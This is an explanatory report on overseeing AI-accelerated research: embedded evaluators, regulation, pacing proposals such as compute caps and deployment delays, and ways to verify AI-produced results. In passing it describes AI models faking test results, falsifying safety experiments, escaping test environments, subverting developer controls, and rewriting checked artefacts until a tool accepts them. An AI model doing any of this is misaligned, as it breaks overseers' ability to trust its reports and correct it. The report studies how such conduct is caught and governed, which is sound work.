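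Even a high level of assurance is of limited use if the company ignores the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. OpenAI has accepted this format for Apollo Research's pilot. One claim is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, and a single clear counterexample in the records would refute it.

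### Examiners' independence, numbers and costs

People who spend months inside a company may come to see it as their own. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks. He says they then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

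Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. So it is hard to avoid the problem by keeping examiners at a distance. Companies could instead rotate the examiners, or have a second team review their conclusions without ever entering the building. Neither remedy would help much if all the examiners came from the same small group of experts.

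Money creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

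Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs outside support, because the work takes a great deal of computing power. If each of Apollo Research's six people used $7,000 worth of AI a day, as the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers do, they would use roughly $3.6 million worth at list prices in four months, or about 85 working days. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot. This is probably the only practical arrangement for a small nonprofit, but it means the company under examination controls how many tests the examiners can run.

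There are also too few qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time experts. Those assessments would answer only one question, and Anthropic's policy alone has four thresholds. Answering four questions, with the same effort for each, would take nearly 50 people.

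The industry could afford fifty experts, but most people with the right skills already work for the companies they would examine. The number of examiners would also have to grow as research speeds up, unless they use AI themselves. Examiners who use AI would face the problem of correlated errors, particularly if they used the company's own models to examine it.

Delay is a problem even with enough staff. METR published its review of automated research in the August report 113 days after the date the report described. A permanent team could shorten the delay by following the evidence as it appears, which is one of the best arguments for embedding examiners. But it will still take time to reach careful conclusions, discuss them with the company and make redactions, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for METR before it releases a model.

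### Licensed private regulators

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind comprehension audits, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a compulsory system called "regulatory markets". Governments would decide what results they want, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods of oversight. Governments would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

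A private regulator could pay higher salaries than most public agencies and change its tests without waiting for new legislation, which matters when a test can become useless within months. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to be able to recognise and punish lenient oversight. It would still need experts of its own for this, though it could need fewer of them because it would be checking a handful of regulators instead of every model. No government has tried this approach for frontier AI.

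*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for using insurers, because insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. Other market-based proposals, including Hadfield and Clark's, seem to it to recreate what already exists. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers carefully. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for an AI catastrophe. The losses might also be larger than any insurer could pay.

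### What the law requires

Current law relies much more on disclosure than on outside examination. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though they need not involve any. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days.

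The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that follow the Code must give evaluators adequate time, computing power and access, and must also bring in independent outside evaluators. They may skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. While auditors are scarce, companies may be able to use the second exception quite often. The Code also ties its main report to a model's release on the European market, so a company may never have to write one for a model it uses only internally.

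The US government has obtained time to test models by asking companies for it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could arrange assessments of its capabilities before the public launch on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling that pledge. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, which suggests that the pledge requires little of companies.

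Internal deployment remains the weakest point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked, but Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.

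## The case for slowing AI research to the speed of review

Anthropic doesn't have to wait for its outside examiners before it puts a new model to work. Some people think it should, and that AI research in general should go no faster than people can check it. They argue that the other proposals fall short because comprehension audits leave most work unexamined, AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and there are too few qualified outsiders. If nobody can speed up review without letting more errors through, the work has to wait for review. In the backlog example, a company that accepted only the 100 changes a day its reviewers can check would have no backlog, but it would give up the other 540.

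Slowing research to the speed of review is easier to justify for a new model than for ordinary code, where someone can usually reverse a mistake. According to CSET's January 2026 workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. If such a model turns out to have a fault, the company has to recheck everything the model worked on, including the tests that should have exposed the fault. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

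*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as one of three things that make AI development safe, along with progress in safety methods and the ability to judge how large a risk is. Restraint matters most when the other two fall behind, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks they have. He wrote in September that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

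Most supporters now talk about "pacing" AI development, meaning choosing how fast it goes, rather than pausing it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. It could mean several things, which would affect a reviewer's workload in quite different ways.

### Safeguards without a stop

An early proposal, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025), set out four safeguards that a workshop of 20 experts had broadly agreed on. None of them addressed the speed of research. By the time AI agents automate most research and engineering, a company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power. By the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities, it should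 also report emerging risks quickly to its government and protect its software from theft.

Clymer and colleagues defined the first of these thresholds as the point at which giving up AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. They also warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

Anthropic may have crossed that threshold within one year. Going by the fourfold gain its researchers reported in March 2026, giving up AI would have cut output to about a quarter, while laying off half the staff would have cut it to roughly half. The conclusion holds even if the true gain was smaller, as long as it was well above twofold. Crossing the threshold would not have required anything to stop, because the thresholds were "communication tools, not triggers for action".

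### Checkpoints, caps and delays

A capability checkpoint is a level of ability, chosen in advance by the company or a regulator, at which development stops until the company has met certain conditions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a version of this proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's internal use, under a defined procedure, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

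Somebody still has to judge whether a model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are good enough. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks disputes about this are unavoidable with today's methods. The outcome therefore depends on whether work continues while the evidence is unclear. If it continues until reviewers can prove a danger, models get through when the tests are poor. Stopping work until reviewers are satisfied means that poor tests delay models instead, which gives the company a reason to pay for better tests.

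A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests reaching the same result with two minimums, for example 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so that auditors would not have to argue about what counts as safety research.

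Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would show that it had kept to a cap:

- It logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code and data.
- It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, and AI and human classifiers sort the jobs. Work that helps capabilities at all counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety.
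- It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
- An outside auditor checks the figures.

In their example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. In the simple economic model from earlier, where labour and computing power matter equally, that cut alone would slow discovery to about 55% of its previous pace. If AI agents do most of the labour, the pace could fall to nearly 30%, because the agents also run on the capped chips.

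A compulsory delay, also called a waiting period or deployment lag, limits which models may do AI research, not how much research is done. Amodei proposes that nobody may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days after it appears. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested a much longer delay, perhaps nine months from the end of training.

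Of these measures, only the cap directly reduces the amount of work that reaches reviewers. During a delay, the older model can keep producing 640 code changes a day, leaving ten reviewers as far behind as before. The delay allows time to examine the new model before it takes over that work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining the two if politically feasible, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting benefits.

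### A three-month delay on a calendar

Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months: A on 1 January, B on 1 March, C on 1 May, D on 1 July and E on 1 September. Without a delay, each model starts doing research on the day it is finished. With a three-month delay, the calendar looks like this:

| Month | Newest model | Model doing the research | Models waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
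| April | B | A | B |
| May | C | A | B, C |
| June | C | B | C |
| July | D | B | C, D |
| August | D | C | D |
| September | E | C | D, E |

The model doing the research is always one or two generations behind the newest. Suppose C has learned to fake test results. Without the delay, C would help to build D throughout May and June. With it, reviewers have until 1 August to catch C, and the company finishes D before C has done any research. (The rule has to cover C's output as well. Otherwise the company could train D on text that C wrote.)

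Each model waits three months, but a new one arrives every two months, so a team that examines them one at a time can spend only two months on each without falling behind. On average, one and a half models are waiting at once, so the company needs 50% more reviewers to use the full three months.

A fixed three-month delay gives reviewers less time for each model when the company finishes models more often. If it finishes one every month, three models are always waiting, and the team has one month for each. If it finishes one every two weeks, six or seven are waiting, and the team has two weeks for each. Every model is still held back for three months, but it spends most of that time in a queue.

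Frequent releases also raise the question of what counts as a new model. Amodei's delay would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving a model in many small steps, none of them significant. If every small change restarted the delay, a company that kept adjusting its newest model could never use it for research. The company would have to stop changing it and wait, which would at least give reviewers a fixed model to examine.

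The calendar also assumes that the company keeps finishing models on schedule with older models doing the research. The company would probably slow down, though perhaps not by much. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions from the AI Futures Project's model. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% compute cap from the same date would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research speeds up further AI research, by a year.

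Anthropic has promised a much shorter wait. As an experiment, when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. That gives reviewers ten working days, the same time METR had to test Mythos 5.1. Even a 90-day wait would have ended before METR published its review of automated research in the August risk report.

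The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days of extra time before people might lose control. This assumes no progress during the waits, but older models would continue the research, and Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would add only two to four weeks.

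### Who has asked for a slowdown

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. Any large developer could prevent such a pause by refusing to join.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, among them Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing down, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

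Pachocki went further in an essay in early September, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies have common safety standards, and wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become compulsory and be enforced by auditors and governments.

Days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, supported the call for pacing.

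Neither of the two governments that matter most backed the calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump rejected one because the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so Beijing was responding to that accusation as well as to the proposal. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, but this complaint does not amount to rejecting limits on AI. By the time of the November essay, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

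### Would rivals gain?

In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. The same argument applies between countries, since Chinese companies may catch up if American ones slow down.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

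The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. It is weak against a delay of two weeks or three months, roughly how long reviewers take to examine a model. It is much stronger against a delay long enough to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations, and resume it slowly if China refused an agreement. Companies in one country can't easily agree on a delay among themselves either, because, as Amodei concedes, some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

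### Could anyone check that the others had slowed down?

To check a rule about which model may do research, an outsider would need to know about every chip the company uses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Enforcing even a simple delay therefore requires something like the records of compute use needed to enforce a compute cap.

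Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points, a company that reported 15% of its computing power for capabilities research might be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. An audit with that margin of error could tell a large slowdown from none, but it couldn't settle a dispute between close rivals.

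Checking whether another country has slowed down is harder. American auditors don't have employee-like access to Chinese companies, nor do Chinese auditors have it to American ones. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. Agreements between governments may therefore have to start with limits that are easy to see, such as a complete halt at known data centres, even though these sacrifice more than a careful cap would.

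### Would safety research slow down too?

Pachocki says the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. If the newest model is also the best at safety research, keeping it idle delays the tools that reviewers are waiting for.

Amodei's waiting period avoids part of the problem because it bans a new model only from research that improves capabilities, so safety teams could use it from the first day. But safety research is where an untrustworthy model could do the most harm. Clymer and colleagues had warned that AI agents might falsify the results of safety experiments, and that companies should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. A more cautious rule would let safety teams study the new model during the wait but not rely on its conclusions.

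An economic model gives some support to the objection. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where a company should get more computing power for safety research. Taking it from capabilities research delays each new capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes people to each level of risk for longer. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers and spending it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

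In that model, slowing down adds almost nothing to a large early investment in safety. But that investment uses computing power to produce safety knowledge. If the scarce resource is people who can check the results, more computing power produces more unchecked safety research, and slowing down would help more than it does in the model. Gan's paper is a small example, since Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code, and one person checked it all.

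### Do the companies profit from asking?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The June call for a pause came a week after the company filed confidential paperwork for the sale. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to get rules that hold back its rivals, which the company denies.

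A leading company may well gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position. A compute cap could even raise its revenue for a while by moving chips from research to paying customers. That motive doesn't make the warning false, and employees of several competing companies signed the July statement. A better test is what a company gives up voluntarily. Anthropic has offered little so far, just 14 days per model and no delay to its share sale.

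Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, concludes that governments, not the industry, should set the pace. Karpf also objects that no government penalties back up METR's role at Anthropic, which is an argument for binding rules.

### Would anyone use the time?

Amodei rejected calls for a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

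A waiting period does not guarantee that anyone checks the model. A company could leave its reviewers working on the next product during the 14 or 90 days, then start using the new model on schedule. The commitment that Häggström quotes limits what Anthropic will do with a new model for 14 days, but it does not make the end of the wait depend on any result.

Combining a delay with a checkpoint would close this gap. The company would hold the model for at least a fixed period, and longer if reviewers had not yet finished a list of checks and resolved the problems they found. A failed comprehension audit would hold up a release in much the same way. The fixed period removes the incentive to hurry the review, and the list prevents the company from waiting out the period without finishing it. But somebody must decide when the checks are good enough, which brings back the disputes that make checkpoints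 hard to enforce.

The think tank IFP proposes a rule that would also influence how companies use the time gained by slowing research. Once automated research crossed a danger threshold, the rule would give companies an incentive to move resources from the risky research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP leaves the exact thresholds to further analysis.

### What binds companies so far

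No law yet limits how fast a company may do AI research or requires it to wait before using a new model in that research. OpenAI voluntarily paused some training after the Hugging Face attack in July, and again in September after agents escaped from another test environment. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also voluntary, and the company calls it an experiment. The safety policy's promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

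Everything stronger remains a proposal, including the 60-to-90-day wait, which Anthropic has not adopted on its own. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in California that was the first attempt to put a cap and a delay into law. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it. For a set period after the last change to a model, a developer could train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate AI research. The legislature has not voted on the bill.

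## How to verify research results produced by AI

Reviewers need ways to check AI-produced research no matter how long a company holds back a new model. The table lists five methods, starting with the one that depends least on human judgement.

| Method | What a pass shows | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means what the paper claims |
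| Rerunning the code | The same code and data give the reported numbers | Whether the experiment was a fair test |
| Independent replication | The finding does not depend on one team's code | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
| AI review | An AI reviewer found no error it rated as serious | How far to trust the reviewer |
| Expert review | A qualified person found the work convincing | Everything, including how closely to read |

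AI review takes less human time than replication, but it comes later in the table because a replication produces a measurement and a review produces an opinion.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. Anthropic and OpenAI both use one called Lean. Lean's small core checks every step, so nobody has to read a proof line by line or trust its author. This method can keep up with AI output. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days.

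Somebody still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a short piece of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. If the misstatement had been true, Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem.

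Most statements are harder to read than this one. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

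*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mismatches occur when AI agents translate whole papers into Lean. The agents translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, and Lean accepted all 20 projects. Two experts then compared each paper with its translation and found that 21 of 494 statements (about 4%) did not match the source. In one case the agents had assumed key facts that they were supposed to prove. The mismatches were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst of these a quarter of the statements did not match.

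A correct formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial with a faulty proof and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the right factorisation, so the faulty argument seemed to have passed. Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean code proves the theorem, but for one intermediate result it needs a stronger assumption than the paper does. They do not say that the paper is wrong there, only that Lean has not checked that step. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the step elsewhere.

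They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. AI can do much of the comparison between papers and formal statements, but people will have to settle some cases.

### What the lattice proofs left open

Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 raised the separate question of what a correct theorem means in practice. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's AI found a quantum attack on some of these problems, along with results that support the security of other lattice systems. The four papers came with Lean proofs.

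The attack applies to structured lattices, which are used in the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The theorem describes how the attack's running time grows as the problem gets larger, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could break the standards at the sizes people use. In a made-up example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*². The new attack is faster once *n* exceeds about 1,020, but at *n* = 256 it takes 2¹⁰¹⁶ steps while the old one takes 2²⁵⁶.

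Anthropic shared the results of the real attack with several cryptographers two weeks before the Cryptography Incident Review Group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel estimated that even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each component of the lattice, but the standards fix that size at 256 and increase security by adding components.

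The panel advised continuing the move to the new standards but choosing their highest security levels where possible, because it expects the attack to improve soon. This expectation is an expert judgement that could not have been proved. The panel also used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would need, so even this human assessment relied partly on AI.

Richard DeMillo, who writes the blog Number 10, adds in *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a correct formal proof does not show that the formal statement matches every claim in the published papers. After Lean had checked the lattice proofs, people therefore still needed to check what the theorems state and what they mean for encryption.

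### Rerunning and repeating experiments

Most AI research consists of experiments, and the easiest way to check one is to run its code again. This requires the code, the data and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., August 2026), a survey, examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had released. Developers had published code for 83% of the systems, but had published the seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An outsider can therefore run most of these systems but often cannot repeat the particular experiment behind a claim.

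Developers reported checking the novelty of results for only 38% of the systems. That figure is less certain because the survey's two coders agreed less often about novelty than about released files. In nine of the systems, the AI tried something, looked at the result and chose the next step on its own. Only one of the nine used an externally validated check to test its results as it worked, and that system predates large language models.

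Rerunning code catches invented numbers and some reporting mistakes. It doesn't catch bugs in the code, because they recur in the rerun. It also doesn't reveal that a researcher reported only the best of many runs, because the original seed reproduces the same lucky result.

In an independent replication, someone reimplements the experiment from its description and runs it with new seeds, preferably on other data or another model. This can expose bugs in the original experiment and results that were due to chance. It can also show how far a finding extends, as when Anthropic's weak-supervision method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But a replication can take as much computing power as the original, so a company whose research output grew tenfold would have to choose which results matter enough to replicate, unless its budget grew in proportion.

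AI agents can do much of the work of replication. However, two agents may misread a description in the same way, just as two AI reviewers may miss the same error.

### Freezing the claim before checking it

In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose a procedure for ensuring that a check tests what the author claimed. Their framework, published in November, separates the claim made in the paper, the artefact a tool runs (such as a Lean theorem or a statistics script), and the verdict the tool returns. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but no tool can guarantee that the artefact matches the claim. An AI that keeps rewriting an artefact until a tool accepts it can easily end up with one that no longer matches the claim.

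Researchers tried the checking stage on two short claims. One was that the largest value of *x*·e⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. Before running anything, the system froze the wording so that nobody could later replace the claim with an easier one. It also detected that 0.37 could be exact or rounded and that the answer might depend on which, so it split the claim in two and checked both versions.

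The system used three tools whose answers can be trusted for different reasons. Lean gives formal proofs, the Wolfram Language manipulates formulas, and MATLAB combines formulas with numerical calculation. For each tool, the AI wrote new code from the frozen wording instead of adapting its earlier code, so that a mistake would be less likely to spread.

The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Lean and the Wolfram Language disproved the exact version and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value but could not show that it was the maximum, so the system recorded its answer as inconclusive. The AI also translated each artefact literally back into plain language, which makes a mismatch easier for a person to notice.

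After these checks, an auditor, which may be an AI, examines the source, the frozen claims and the final artefacts without seeing the reasoning that produced them. The auditor compares each artefact with its claim and records every difference. It also changes one assumption or number at a time and reruns the check. If a check still passes after the auditor removes an assumption that the claim needs, the check does not test that assumption.

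A person makes decisions at four points:

- Before the checks, the person states the claims, what would count as confirming them and any particular reading that is intended.
- After the checks, the person reviews how the system interpreted the claims. In the example, the author would say whether 0.37 was exact.
- After the audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch: try again, accept it with a label, openly change the claim, or stop and list what remains unproved.
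- At the end, the person approves the verdicts or turns them down, chooses any corrections to the paper, and settles doubtful entries in a record of which decisions were human and which were the AI's.

Freezing a claim takes almost no effort, and a company could start doing it now for its safety experiments. The rest of the framework is mostly untested. Eigner and colleagues ran neither the audit nor the final stage on their example, and they have not measured how many mismatches the procedure catches or how much time it takes. In their version, one AI writes all the artefacts and does the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way every time. They suggest having another model or a person repeat a sample of the audits.

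Another version, for statistics, runs each analysis in both Python and R. If the two results agree, the calculation is probably right for that data and plan, but it may still have been the wrong analysis to do.

### Filtering results before experts read them

When AI produces thousands of possible results, experts need a way to decide which to read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter for this called OSVerify. Given a limit on the share of valid results it may lose, OSVerify rejects as many invalid ones as it can. Accuracy would be a poor goal for such a filter, because if only 10 of 1,000 candidates are valid, a filter that rejects all 1,000 is useless but still 99% accurate.

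OSVerify works in two steps. First, a model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, with the full text available for context. It should list anything that might be wrong, even if many of the suspected errors turn out to be false alarms. Second, a model judges each suspected error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one suspected error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

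One specific objection should be easier to judge than a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model separated good from bad better when it judged individual objections than when it judged whole solutions, scoring 0.90 instead of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Asking a model to vote more times on whole solutions eventually stopped helping.

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on mathematics problems whose solutions people had already classified as valid or invalid. When at most 5% of valid solutions could be rejected, one model using OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions to research-level problems, compared with 36% when it voted on whole solutions. Across their tests, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions left for people to read by an average of 46%. Training the model that judges the objections increased this reduction to 57%.

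How much reading remains depends on how rare valid results are. If a share *p* of candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share *d* of the invalid ones and loses a share *l* of the valid ones, the number of results experts read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *l*)).

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are valid, and a filter rejects 95% of the invalid ones but also wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones. It passes nine valid candidates and about 50 of the 990 invalid ones, so experts read about 59 candidates instead of 1,000. The other rows of the table use the best rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured when 10% of valid candidates were wrongly rejected.

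| Filter | Invalid results rejected | Results experts read | Read per valid result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hypothetical | 95% | 59 | 6.5 |
| OSVerify, competition problems (Putnam100) | 92.3% | 85 | 9.5 |
| OSVerify, competition problems (Hard2Verify) | 85.7% | 151 | 17 |
| OSVerify, research-level problems | 65.4% | 352 | 39 |

On research-level problems, experts would have to read about six times as many results as with the hypothetical filter. The tests deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer, so better models would probably reject more. But Nie and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test using the same solutions they then scored. A company checking new results would have to set the threshold in advance and might do worse.

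With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases do not show how many mistakes it failed to find.

The method suits discovery, where losing a rare valid result is a serious loss and experts read whatever passes. For a safety claim, accepting a false result may do more harm than rejecting a valid one, so a company would have to limit false acceptances first.

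### AI reviewers and research papers

Experimental papers are harder to grade than mathematical proofs, which are either valid or not. Developers have often tested AI reviewers by comparing their verdicts with conference decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes and reviews papers. Its reviewer predicted the decisions of a large AI conference about as well as one human committee predicts another's. Both were right 66% of the time when accepted and rejected papers are given equal weight as groups.

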